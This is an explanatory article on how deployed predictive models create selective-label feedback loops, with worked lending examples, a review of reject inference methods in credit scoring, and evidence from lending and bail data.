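# How Deployed Predictive Models Distort the Data They Learn From

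## How a prediction decides which outcomes are recorded

A predictive model is a formula, fitted to past cases, that estimates how likely some outcome is in a new case. Lenders use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay, courts whether a defendant will return for trial, and hospitals whether a patient has a disease. To fit a model, an institution needs the features and label of each past case. The features are what it knew at the time, such as income or credit history, and the label is the outcome it recorded later, such as whether the borrower repaid. Training means finding the formula whose estimates best match the labels.

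In many of these uses, a label exists only for the cases that an earlier decision selected. A bank finds out whether a person repays only if it lends the money. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem selective labels in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their example was bail, where anyone can observe whether a defendant misses a court date only if the judge has released that defendant. Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020), in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story*, trace the problem to earlier work by Helmbold and colleagues on "apple tasting", in which a learner discovers the truth only about the cases it has judged positive.

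Selective labels are a problem even when people make all the decisions. When a model makes the decisions and the institution retrains it on the results, selective labels create a feedback loop in which the model's predictions shape the training data for its next version.

### Round the cycle

The sequence is much the same in most applications. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, write it down as a short repeating procedure, which for a lender looks like this:

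1. A person applies, and the lender collects the features.
2. The model turns the features into a score, here an estimated probability of repayment.
3. The lender compares the score with a fixed threshold.
4. If the score reaches the threshold, the lender approves the loan; otherwise it refuses.
5. For an approved loan, the lender eventually records whether the borrower repaid. For a refused applicant it keeps the features and has no label.
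6. The lender adds the newly labelled cases to its data, retrains the model and returns to step 1.

Engineers usually retrain a model to keep it current. When outcomes are recorded only for people the previous version scored highly, the new data may add nothing about the cases where the model is most wrong.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan in every round, and the lender knows only whether each applicant is type A or type B. The 600 applicants of type A repay 80% of the time and the 400 of type B repay 70% of the time, but the lender does not know these rates. It has lent to type A for years, so its estimate for that group is close to 80%. It has made only 20 loans to type B, and 9 of those borrowers repaid, so its estimate for type B is 45%. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance of repayment is 60% or more.

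The lender therefore approves all type A applicants and no type B applicants. Of its 600 new borrowers, 480 repay, so the recorded repayment rate is 80%. If it had lent to all 1,000 applicants, 760 would have repaid, or 76%. When the lender retrains its model, it adds 600 type A cases and no type B cases, so its estimate for type B stays at 45% in every later round, based on the same 9 repayments out of 20. In each round it rejects 400 people, 280 of whom would have repaid.

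This costs the lender money as well. If it breaks even at a 60% repayment rate, a repaid loan earns 0.4 units and a default costs 0.6. Type A then brings in 120 units a round, and type B would have brought in another 40. The lender misses a quarter of the profit it could have made, and this loss does not appear in its accounts.

Now suppose chance had gone the other way and 18 of the 20 early borrowers of type B had repaid. The estimate would be 90%, twenty points too high. The lender would approve all 400 applicants, about 280 would repay, and the new estimate would be 298 out of 420, or 71%, so one round would remove nearly all the error. If type B actually repaid only half the time, approving them would be a mistake, but the first round would lower the estimate to about 52%, below the threshold, and the lender would stop. Wrong approvals lose the lender money, but they don't last because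 each one produces a label that helps correct the estimate, while a wrong rejection persists because it produces no label.

When the true rate is 70%, a sample of 20 early loans yields an estimate below 60% about 11% of the time. With 200 loans, the chance is about one in a thousand. The problem therefore mostly affects groups that the institution has seldom dealt with.

### Why more rounds do not help

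The two-type example is simple, but its result also holds in more general models. Jiang and colleagues studied a learner that starts from a random sample with full labels and afterwards updates only on the cases it approves. One kind of case makes up a tenth of the population and shares no features with the rest. If its true value is only slightly above the cutoff, there is a fixed probability that the first estimate falls below the cutoff. If it does, the learner never collects another label of that kind, and its total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem*, Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues (2021) describe this outcome as a lender's algorithm getting stuck with a self-fulfilling model.

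Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*. Some common training methods change a model only in response to its errors on the training data. If the model makes no errors on the approved cases, the updated rule still refuses everyone the old rule refused. A lender that starts with too strict a rule and trains this way cannot loosen it, however often it retrains, even though the best rule is a simple threshold that the method could represent.

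Both results depend on assumptions that real systems only partly meet. Most models share information between cases, so thousands of new type A loans may shift the estimate for type B if the two types have similar incomes or jobs. That shift can correct an estimate that had stopped improving, or make it less accurate. Lenders can dependably correct such estimates through exploration, which means approving some applicants the model would refuse and recording their outcomes. Exploration costs money at the time, so lenders do not do it by default.

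### What the records can and cannot estimate

So far the model has made every decision. In practice, people make many of the decisions, or made those in the historical records, and they act on information that nobody records. Let X be the recorded features, U the unrecorded information the decision maker acted on, and Y the outcome. For a refused loan applicant, Y is the repayment that would have followed if the lender had approved the loan. Let S be 1 if the records contain Y and 0 if they do not.

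In the causal structure that Chen, Li and Mao (2025) draw in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, the observed features X and unobserved factors U both influence the decision and the outcome Y. The decision alone determines S, which indicates whether the outcome is recorded. For example, an applicant's manner in an interview, which the data don't include, may sway the loan officer and may also be related to repayment.

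A model trained on the records estimates P(Y | X, S=1), the probability of the outcome given the features among cases that somebody selected. The lender wants P(Y | X), the probability among everyone with those features. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes this mismatch in settings where humans select the cases.

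The two quantities agree when the labels are missing at random. This means that whether a label is recorded depends only on the features X, which the model also has, not that chance decides which labels are missing. Among people with the same X, the selected and the unselected then have the same outcomes on average. The labels are missing not at random when their recording also depends on some U linked to the outcome. The terms go back to the statistician Donald Rubin in 1976, and usage has varied since, as *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) documents. According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), missing at random is the weakest simple condition under which an analyst can ignore the reason for the gaps and still draw correct conclusions.

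Suppose a loan officer now decides which of the 400 type B applicants get loans. Half of them have a secure job, which the officer learns in conversation and does not record, and these repay 90% of the time. The other half repay 50% of the time, so the average is still 70%. The officer approves 80% of those with a secure job and 20% of the rest. Of the 200 loans made, 164 are repaid, so the recorded repayment rate for type B is 82%. A model trained on these records will overstate type B applicants' average chance of repaying by twelve points, and ten times as many loans approved the same way would not reduce the error.

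The error can't be detected from the records, because they would look identical if type B truly repaid 82% of the time and the officer had approved half of them by tossing a coin. *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021) says that, in general, no one can determine from the data whether labels are missing at random. An analyst has to justify that assumption from knowledge of how the decisions were made.

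Overlap is a separate requirement. Every kind of case must have some chance of its outcome being recorded, or in symbols P(S=1 | X) > 0 for every X that occurs. Overlap fails when decision makers all agree on a decision that leaves the outcome unrecorded. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If no judge releases these defendants, no data set will contain their outcomes after release, and a model can only estimate them by extrapolating from other groups.

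A fixed threshold is the extreme case of this failure, because outcomes are recorded with probability 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. One standard correction, inverse propensity weighting, weights each recorded case by one over its chance of being recorded, so a borrower who had a one-in-four chance of approval counts as four applicants. This method can't correct for the people below a fixed threshold, because it has no recorded cases from that group to weight.

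Which of the two requirements fails tends to depend on who makes the decision. When a model decides alone, using only X, the labels are missing at random because nothing outside X affects the decision, but there is no overlap. When people decide, they disagree often enough to leave some overlap, but they also act on U. A lender that replaces its loan officers with a model and a cutoff therefore gets labels that are missing at random but loses the overlap.

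Current theory still relies on both conditions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers by assuming that labels are missing at random given the features and that overlap is strict. When the decision maker knew more than the data contain, the paper obtains only a range of possible answers. The range can be wide. In the two-type example, the lender has 480 repayments, 120 defaults and 400 blanks. Without assumptions about the blanks, it can conclude only that the repayment rate for all applicants is between 48% and 88%.

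### A sound model with nothing under part of it

Selection on X alone does not have to bias a model. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, show that when testing decisions depend only on recorded information, a model trained only on tested patients can still converge on the right P(Y | X). Similarly, if repayment rises with income along a curve whose shape is known, a lender can fit the curve to its well-paid borrowers and get the correct value for everyone else. But Chang and Wiens point out that sharp, threshold-like decisions leave gaps in the training data, and the lender cannot check the curve's shape where it has no data.

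Kilbertus and colleagues measured this effect using published data on FICO scores, the standard American credit scores. They imagined a new bank that wants to lend to anyone whose chance of repayment exceeds 70% but does not know how scores relate to repayment. The bank starts with a cautious cutoff, collects repayment data from its borrowers, fits a logistic curve (a standard S-shaped formula for probabilities) and then lends according to the curve. The researchers repeated this for starting cutoffs between 500 and 800, drawing 10,000 scores each time so that a lack of data could not explain the results, and tested each resulting rule on a simulated population of a million.

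Starting cutoffs of 650 or more produced essentially useless rules, while some lower cutoffs produced rules close to the best possible one. A lower starting cutoff can therefore help, but Kilbertus and colleagues prove that it does not solve the problem in general, because any hard cutoff leaves part of the population permanently unobserved.

Valdrighi and colleagues construct an extreme case in which everybody has a good outcome and nobody reacts to the model. Their model has a single adjustable weight, and the best weight is zero when all labels are available. But any positive weight selects only one tenth of the population, all of whom have good outcomes, and retraining on them drives the weight to the largest value allowed. The gap between the retrained model and the one trained on all labels is as large as the set-up permits. The case is artificial, and the model is too simple to express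 "everyone repays". It shows how large the error can get, but not how large it usually is.

### Why the usual test misses it

Under selective labels, testing a model on held-back labelled cases doesn't correct for the selection, because those cases have passed through the same filter as the training cases. Chen and colleagues state formally that as the sample grows, the measured error converges to the error rate among selected cases, which generally differs from the rate in the population.

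In the two-type example, the model predicts that type A applicants will repay, and the lender's records show that it is wrong for 20% of them. It predicts that type B applicants will not repay and is wrong for 70% of them, but the lender has no records of those errors. The model's error rate over all 1,000 applicants is 40%, whereas predicting repayment for everybody would give an error rate of 24%. Testing on the lender's records gives the model an error rate of 20%, half its true value, and a larger test set drawn from the same records would not correct this.

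Checks for unfairness are distorted in the same way. One common measure, equality of opportunity, compares groups by the share of deserving people who get a positive decision. For loans, the deserving people are those who would repay. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that this measure always shows a gap of zero when an institution computes it on accepted people only, because everyone in that sample has been accepted. If types A and B were two ethnic groups, the true shares would be 100% and 0%, but the audit would show no gap.

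The missing labels make it hard to establish how much this matters in a real system. De-Arteaga and colleagues tried to do so using 83,311 referrals to the child maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the county observes whether a child is later removed from home only if the referral was investigated. The researchers found little sign of a problem in the real records. A model trained on investigated cases also gave low risk to the calls that workers confidently set aside, and adding those calls to the training data as negatives barely changed its measured performance. The check was limited, though, because workers had set few calls aside with such confidence.

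They then altered the data so that every call without a very high chance of investigation went uninvestigated and had a known negative outcome. A model trained only on the investigated calls did badly on the others, but looked fine when tested only on investigated calls.

The problem is most serious when a test is used to decide whether a model should take over from people. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for the comparison come from the decision system the model is meant to improve.

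### Missing, skewed and changed

Three things can go wrong when a prediction leads to a decision, and people often run them together.

A label is missing when the lender has no outcome for an applicant. Missing labels do little harm by themselves. If the lender had chosen 600 of its 1,000 applicants by lottery, 400 labels would be missing, but the repayment rate in its records would still be close to 76%.

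The recorded cases can be a skewed sample of the population. This selection bias is why the lender's records have an 80% repayment rate and no recent borrowers of type B.

The decision can change the outcome itself. Suppose the lender accepts type B but charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the larger payments reduce repayment from 70% to 55%. The records are complete and accurate, but they describe how type B repays at the higher rate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses a loan of this kind to introduce performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the population or the outcomes it is about. Accepting applicants by lottery would correct a skewed sample, but the lender would not learn how type B repays at the ordinary rate without also varying the rate.

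Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sort feedback loops more fully in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. They reviewed 24 papers on feedback in automated decisions and distinguished five loops by the part of the process that the decision alters. All five can occur in lending, sometimes at once.

| Feedback loop | What the decision alters | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
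| Sampling | Who comes forward | A group with many refusals stops applying |
| Individual | The person's real circumstances | A loan makes the borrower more, or less, able to repay |
| Feature | The recorded description of the person | Repaying a loan raises the credit score |
| ML model | The data for training and testing | Only approved applicants get a repayment label |
| Outcome | The result being predicted | A higher interest rate causes a default |

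Pagan and colleagues call the individual and feature loops adversarial when people respond strategically, for instance by opening several lines of credit to improve their score without becoming better able to repay. The lender that never learns about type B is in the ML model loop. If type B applicants stop applying, the lender is also in the sampling loop, and it no longer records even the features of the people it misjudges.

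Prediction errors can shrink even in a feedback loop. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that recommends an item to users whose predicted interest is above one half, and retrains only on the users who received the recommendation. For the more interested of two groups, the prediction error soon fell to almost zero. For the other group, it stayed large for a long time but eventually shrank too, because a few members happened to score above the cutoff and their clicks slowly corrected the model.

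## Consumer credit: models trained only on approved borrowers

A lender can find out how biased its records are by lending to some applicants without looking at their scores. Hardly any published studies have had such data. Monedo, an online lender that made small consumer loans in Spain, lent to 1,967 applicants this way. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues used those loans to measure how much a lender loses by training and testing models only on approved borrowers, and to compare the usual ways of correcting for the bias.

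### What the random loans showed

Monedo's data cover 59,593 applications from 2013 to 2019. Its scorecard, a model that scores applicants, approved 39,579 of them and rejected 18,047. The other 1,967 applicants got loans without being scored, forming a random check sample that includes people the scorecard would normally refuse. Monedo held 2,409 features on each applicant. More than half came from bank transactions, and others described the person's job, earlier applications, device and clicks on the application form. A borrower counted as bad after falling behind for at least three months in a row, and as good after repaying on time.

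Of the approved borrowers, 39% turned out bad. In the random sample the figure was 66%.

These two rates also give a rough estimate of how many of the applicants Monedo refused would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues put its usual approval rate at 20% to 40%. If 39% of approved borrowers went bad and 66% of all applicants would have, then 73% to 84% of the refused applicants would have gone bad. (The data must leave out some of Monedo's rejections. The 18,047 it includes imply a 69% approval rate, at which more than 100% of the refused applicants would have had to go bad.) So most of Monedo's refusals were right, unlike the refusals of type B applicants in the previous section's example, but 16% to 27% of the refused applicants would have repaid.

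### Five hundred rounds of simulated lending

A real lender can't compare its scorecard with one trained on every applicant's outcome, so Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender. They drew good and bad applicants from overlapping distributions. In the first round, the lender ranks applicants on one strong feature, which stands in for a credit bureau's score, and lends to those at the top. It trains its first scorecard on those borrowers, then follows the retraining cycle described earlier with a new batch of applicants each round. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times, with 500 rounds in each run. In every round they also trained an "oracle" model on the outcomes of both accepted and rejected applicants.

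Their main measure was the bad rate among the applicants a scorecard ranks as safest, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%. Evaluating the scorecard on approved borrowers gave an estimated bad rate of 1.4%, but the actual rate was 21% when it chose from a representative set of new applicants. A lender that relied on the estimate would have had about fifteen times as many defaults as it expected.

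The oracle's bad rate was on average 5.98 percentage points lower than the scorecard's. That difference is the loss from training only on approved borrowers. The scorecard improved from round to round as its data grew, but it stayed behind the oracle throughout.

In this simulation, the scorecard had every feature and nobody overrode it, so the labels were missing at random. The problem was a lack of overlap between the approved borrowers and the population. On one feature, no approved borrower had a value between −3 and 1, where the population's values were most common. Training loss and testing error grew as the simulated lender approved a smaller share of applicants.

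### Guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid

Lenders have tried for decades to use the applications they turned down, either by supplying the missing labels or by otherwise correcting for their absence. The credit industry calls this reject inference. Every method relies on some assumption about the rejected applicants.

The crudest method counts every rejected applicant as a defaulter. This assumes that the old scorecard never refused anyone who would have repaid, but the Monedo figures suggest that it often did. Some lenders instead label rejected applicants using a credit bureau's score, which assumes that the bureau's model sorts them correctly.

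A second family of methods relies on the lender's own scorecard. In the version with a score cutoff, the analyst trains a scorecard on approved borrowers, applies it to the rejects, labels those above a certain risk as bad and the rest as good, and retrains on both groups. This assumes that the pattern among approved borrowers also holds among rejects. When the scorecard is wrong about a group, the method makes the error worse. The lender in the two-type example estimates that 45% of type B applicants repay, but needs a repayment rate of 60%. A cutoff at 60% would label all 400 rejected type B applicants as bad, and retraining would lower the estimate from 45% (9 repayments out of 20) to 2% (9 out of 420).

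Parcelling makes some allowance for rejects being riskier than their scores suggest. The analyst divides applicants into bands by score and assumes a default rate for the rejects in each band, usually above the rate among approved borrowers in that band. If 20% of approved borrowers in a band defaulted, the analyst might assume 30% for the rejects and label a random 30% of them as bad. Parcelling can therefore handle labels that are missing not at random if the analyst guesses the extra risk correctly, but the lender can't confirm the guess from its own records.

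Reweighting supplies no labels. It is a form of inverse propensity weighting, so it needs labels that are missing at random and some overlap.

The Heckman model, which the economist James Heckman published in 1979, is designed to estimate the effect of unrecorded factors. Suppose the lender approves a person when a·X + u > 0, and the person defaults when b·X + e > 0. Here X is the recorded features, u is everything else that affects approval, and e is everything else that affects default. The model assumes that u and e follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, the labels are missing at random. If loan officers notice something reassuring that nobody records, such as a secure job, then ρ is negative. Among approved people with features X, the average of e is ρ·λ(a·X), where λ(z) is the normal density at z divided by the normal cumulative probability at z. The analyst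 first estimates a from all applications, approved or not, then calculates λ for each borrower and adds it to the default model as a feature whose coefficient estimates ρ.

Self-learning labels only the rejects that a model scores as clearly good or clearly bad. The analyst trains the model on approved borrowers, scores the rejects, adds the newly labeled ones to the training data, retrains and repeats. This assumes that extreme scores are accurate, but they become less accurate the more a reject differs from the borrowers in the training data. Labeling mistakes in early rounds also affect later ones.

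Kozodoi and colleagues developed a more cautious version called bias-aware self-learning. It drops the rejects who differ most from approved borrowers, because guesses about them are unreliable, and those who differ least, because they add little information. A logistic regression labels the remaining rejects, and a more flexible model built from decision trees scores new applicants. Using two models lowers the risk of one model reinforcing its own errors. The method labels more rejects as bad than as good, and it stops once a test that includes rejects shows no further gain.

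The researchers trained a scorecard with each method on Monedo's data and tested it on the random check sample. The table gives the bad rate among the safest-ranked applicants, as in the simulation, and the AUC. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen bad borrower as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Method | AUC | Bad rate among those the scorecard would approve |
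|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejects | .7984 | 23.9% |
| Count all rejects as bad | .6676 | 31.4% |
| Label by credit bureau score | .7978 | 25.1% |
| Score cutoff | .8033 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | .8038 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | .8040 | 23.5% |
| Heckman model, two-step | .8034 | 23.8% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | .8166 | 22.1% |

Counting every rejected applicant as a defaulter gave worse results than ignoring rejects. The established methods were mostly within a percentage point of ignoring them. Bias-aware self-learning lowered the bad rate by 1.8 points, or 18 fewer defaults per thousand loans. In the simulation, where the possible gain can be measured against the oracle, it recovered about 25% of the loss. Ordinary self-learning had a bad rate of 23.9% on Monedo's data, the same as ignoring rejects. The largest improvement came from leaving out rejects who were too different from or too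 similar to the approved borrowers.

That fits another result from the simulation. Methods that labelled every reject produced training data whose features matched the population almost perfectly, yet some of the resulting scorecards performed worse than the one that ignored rejects. The best versions of self-learning labelled only 3% to 9% of rejects. Adding more rejects made the sample more representative, but their labels were guesses, and beyond a small share of rejects the labelling errors outweighed the benefit.

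Ribeiro and Raimundo's *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025) also labels only the rejected applicants closest to accepted ones. A later version, *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, reports a trade-off between ordinary predictive accuracy and a measure designed for reject inference. Their method beat established methods on the new measure but was only competitive on AUC.

### When the Heckman model wins

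The Heckman model is designed for labels that are missing not at random. To create such labels, Kozodoi and colleagues hid one of three features from the simulated scorecard and overrode a growing share of its decisions based on that feature. The Heckman model beat bias-aware self-learning when they overrode more than 20% of applications, though the paper's discussion puts the threshold at 25%. With few overrides, it did very badly. The researchers attribute this to approval and default being so closely related when the scorecard is accurate that the model has little information to separate them.

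Monedo approved loans automatically, so few unrecorded factors could have influenced its decisions, and on its data the Heckman model did no better than ignoring rejected applicants. This may not hold for other lenders. A bank can't tell from its loan records whether labels are missing at random, but it can count how often its staff overrule the scorecard, which is useful evidence for choosing a method.

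### Including rejected applicants in the test

Most studies of reject inference have tested their methods on approved borrowers, which can reverse how the methods rank. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), counting all rejects as bad looked better than ignoring them when tested on approved borrowers, but worse when tested on an unbiased sample. Parcelling looked worst on approved borrowers, but on the unbiased sample it had a better AUC than counting all rejects as bad.

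A lender without a random check sample can still include its rejects in the test. Kozodoi and colleagues propose a procedure they call Bayesian evaluation:

1. Keep the recorded labels of the approved borrowers.
2. For each rejected applicant, take the probability of default from an existing scorecard.
3. Give the applicant a random label, bad with that probability and good otherwise.
4. Compute the AUC, or whatever measure is wanted, on approved and rejected applicants together.
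5. Repeat with new random labels until the average settles.

In the two-type example, the lender's model misclassifies 40% of all applicants, but a test on its own borrowers gives an error rate of 20%. Bayesian evaluation assigns random labels to the 400 type B applicants, and 45% of them, or 180, are labeled as people who would have repaid. The model predicts default for all 400, so it gets those 180 wrong, plus the 120 type A borrowers who defaulted. The estimated error rate is therefore 30%, halfway between the test result and the true rate. The remaining gap comes from the same mistaken 45%.

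On Monedo's data the improvement was larger. Testing on approved borrowers gave an AUC that was off from the scorecard's true value by .1234, while Bayesian evaluation was off by .0111. Bayesian evaluation also reduced the typical error in the estimated bad rate from 3.6 points to 1.3. Standard statistical corrections were much less accurate. Reweighting the test data gave an AUC error of .1277, slightly worse than no correction. A doubly robust estimator, which combines weights with predicted outcomes, had three times the uncorrected test's error on the bad rate.

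The probabilities are the weak point because they come from a scorecard trained on approved borrowers. Kozodoi and colleagues tested this in the simulation by randomly flipping labels and by shifting the probabilities up or down. The estimates got worse, but even with badly corrupted probabilities they were closer to the truth than estimates from a test on approved borrowers. This was also true when unrecorded factors influenced approval.

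To compare the value of better training and better testing, the researchers assumed loans averaging $375 at 17.33% interest. Bias-aware self-learning raised profit by as much as 2.07 cents per dollar lent. Bayesian evaluation raised it by as much as 5.67 cents, because it let the lender choose a better approval rate. The paper also gives a gain of $29.27 on an average loan, but that would be 7.8 cents per dollar, which exceeds the 5.67-cent maximum. Both methods require a lender to keep data on people it refused, which raises privacy questions that the researchers acknowledge but don't try to answer.

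### Retraining that looks like progress

Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, studied what a bank would notice if it retrained this way. Their simulated bank first trains a model on a random sample of customers. In each later round, it adds to its training data only the applicants its latest model accepts. They ran the simulation on data from credit card customers in Taiwan and on loans from two online platforms, PPDai in China and LendingClub in the United States, and compared the bank's model with an oracle that had every outcome.

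Over the rounds, the bank's model lost a little accuracy while its recall rose steadily. Recall is the share of cases in one class, called the positive class, that the model identifies. The paper warns that an observer without the oracle would wrongly conclude that the system was getting better. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Illusion of Improvement*, tested several reject inference methods in a retraining cycle and reported the opposite, with accuracy improving while recall collapsed.

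The likely reason is that the two papers treat the positive class differently. The 2026 paper evaluates how well a model screens out defaulters, so its recall is the share of defaulters the model catches. The 2025 paper defines repayers as positive, but its starting figures don't fit that definition. It reports a recall of 34% and an accuracy of 82% on the Taiwanese data, where 78% of customers repaid. A model that recognised only 34% of the repayers would be wrong about more than half of all customers, so the two figures are compatible only if defaulters are the positive class.

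When defaulters are the positive class, one unchanged model can produce either pattern, depending on which cases the bank adds to its records. Take 1,000 of the Taiwanese customers, of whom 221 default. The model flags 109 people as likely defaulters, and 75 of them do default. If the bank lends to the other 891, it will record 745 repayments and 146 defaults. The model is right on 84% of those records, up from 82% for all 1,000 customers, but it catches none of the defaulters because the bank refused everyone it flagged. Accuracy improves and recall collapses, as in the 2026 paper. If a simulation instead adds only the 109 flagged people to its records, the model is right for 69% of them and catches every defaulter among them, so accuracy gradually falls and recall rises, as in the 2025 paper.

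The 2025 simulation adds everyone the model classifies as positive. If its code counted defaulters as positive, as the starting figures suggest, it added the applicants a bank would refuse. A bank's own metrics can still mislead it, but the 2026 paper is more reliable on the direction of the error.

Scarone and Baeza-Yates also tested exploration as a remedy in that paper, and found that approving 2% to 5% of the applicants the bank would otherwise reject was enough to reveal how severe the feedback loop was, at almost no cost. Judged by accuracy, the bank should not have explored at all, but exploring made it better at screening out defaulters. In the two-type example, a 5% rate means 20 loans to type B applicants in each round, of which about 14 would be repaid. The lender's estimate of type B's repayment rate would rise from 45% to about 58% after one round and 62% after two, and the lender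 would start approving the whole group.

The near-zero cost may not hold for applicants whom a real lender would refuse. LendingClub's labels exist only for loans that investors funded, and the Taiwanese customers already had credit cards, so a real lender had accepted even the "rejected" applicants in these experiments. At Monedo, perhaps three-quarters or more of the refused applicants would have defaulted. At the interest rate above, and if each default lost half the amount owed, lending to them would lose roughly 25 to 32 cents per dollar. A small number of such loans may still be worth the loss, and later sections discuss how to choose them.

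### What one bank's records could not settle

Researchers have long disagreed about reject inference. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some think any benefit is pure chance, while others consider it good practice with moderate gains. Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2021) object in *Reject inference methods in credit scoring* that most of the methods are merely empirical. Banasik and Crook (2005) note in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection* that many researchers attribute the need for reject inference to unrecorded factors.

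If that is the problem, more careful labelling will not solve it, and the analyst has to estimate how strongly acceptance was related to repayment after accounting for the recorded features. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) shows how hard this is by revisiting a 2013 study he co-wrote. A German bank had used a scorecard with 13 characteristics to accept 4,000 of 9,780 consumer credit applications, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted.

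The 2013 analysis depended on a shadow variable, a feature that predicts repayment but plays no part in the lender's decision once the other features and the outcome are fixed. Suppose people who have lived longer at one address repay more often, and the bank ignores this. If accepted applicants have still lived at their addresses longer than rejected applicants with the same other characteristics, the bank must have been picking better payers by some other means. The size of the difference shows how well it did so.

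The 2013 team chose months at the current address because it had the least influence on acceptance. Bücker reproduced the original estimates almost exactly and then checked whether months at the current address also predicted repayment. It barely did, with a test statistic of 0.33 against a conventional minimum of 10.

As a result, the data hardly constrain the answer. The published estimate implies that the odds of acceptance were 939 times as high for a good risk as for a bad risk with the same recorded characteristics. Bücker's 95% range runs from 1.6 to about 630,000 times, and he does not guarantee that its actual coverage is 95%. At the 99% level, the range has no lower limit.

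None of the other characteristics would have done better. Four of the 13, including months at the address, might have had no influence on the bank's decision, but all four were weak predictors of default. The credit bureau score was the only strong predictor, and it was among the strongest influences on acceptance. Bücker proves that this was to be expected, because a scorecard built to predict default uses any feature that helps. A predictive feature can have no influence on acceptance only if the scorecard cannot represent its effect, for example if default is common at both ends of a scale but the scorecard allows only straight-line effects. He ran the same check on 1,839,397 LendingClub applications from 2014 and again found no usable shadow variable.

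Reweighting fails on the German data too, because the accepted and rejected applicants overlap so little. The bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers and 6.5% of new ones. Some accepted applicants had an estimated one in 300 chance of acceptance, which gave them a weight of about 300. The weighted records of all 9,780 applications contain about as much information as 342 equally weighted cases.

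The case for reject inference is therefore fairly narrow. At Monedo, an automated lender with a random sample to check against, a cautious method produced a modest gain. The German bank had no such sample, and the size of the correction it needed depended on an assumption that could not be tested with its data. A random sample also removes much of the need for inference, since it gives the lender actual outcomes for people it would have refused. Monedo's sample had fewer borrowers than features, so it was too small to replace the training data, but it was large enough to show which methods worked.

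### Who goes without credit

The evidence on which groups lose access to credit is indirect. As in the two-type example, the clearest candidates are people new to the lender. The German bank rejected more than nine in ten of its 3,872 new applicants, so it learned very little about whether they would have repaid. They may well have been worse risks on average.

Most evidence on sex and race comes from loan prices. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited 79,251 personal loans that a large American online platform made in 2019, with approval and pricing fully automated. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to every group should earn about the same return. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year, compared with 8.3% for men. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

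The researchers traced part of these gaps to risk estimates that were too high for women and too low for Black borrowers. The platform withheld its score, so they had to build their own risk model from the platform's features. They also used estimates of each borrower's race and sex, because lenders are not allowed to collect either. These results suggest that women paid too much for credit and Black borrowers got relatively favourable terms. Adding race and sex to the model would correct the errors but breach American fair-lending law.

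The audit's profit figures cover only people who received loans. A model that overstates women's risk will tend to reject some women who would have repaid, but Coots and colleagues could not count them. They also could not tell whether the Black applicants the platform rejected were as risky as it estimated.

Refusal can also remove people from the data altogether. Caglayan, Talavera and colleagues (2020) analysed half a million observations from a Chinese peer-to-peer lending platform between 2010 and 2018, and found that women were less likely than men to reapply after a failed application. This sampling loop, described earlier, can also hurt lenders. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a theoretical model, also run on FICO scores, to show that a fairer lending policy can later cost the lender less, because lending decisions change who applies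 in the future.

A low score can also make a person more likely to default. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, tested this using a 14-day cutoff that determines whether an additional credit inquiry counts towards a person's score. One more counted inquiry lowered scores by five points on average. This did not increase defaults among people with clean records. Among people who already had negative marks on their files, default rose by 3.2 percentage points over the next two years, and at least 13% of the relationship between score and default in that group was self-fulfilling. A company that wants accurate forecasts has a reason to limit such defaults. The AUC gives it no such reason, because it measures only how well a score separates defaulters from non-defaulters, and the defaults a score causes raise it.

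## Bail: judging a model when the judge saw more than the data show

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. Bail is release on conditions, often a sum of money that the defendant loses by missing court. Many courts also give the judge a risk score, which uses the defendant's age, charges and criminal record to estimate how likely they are to miss court or commit another crime before trial. The judge and the score both predict what the defendant would do if released, and the court finds out only if the judge releases the defendant.

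A bank has no repayment data on the applicants it refused. A court's records on detained defendants are more misleading because they look complete. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) studied 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020. Defendants who were denied bail were in jail, so only 0.01% of them missed court. Those who had not fully paid their bail appeared 99.3% of the time for the same reason. A model trained on these records would learn that the defendants judges trusted least were the most likely to appear.

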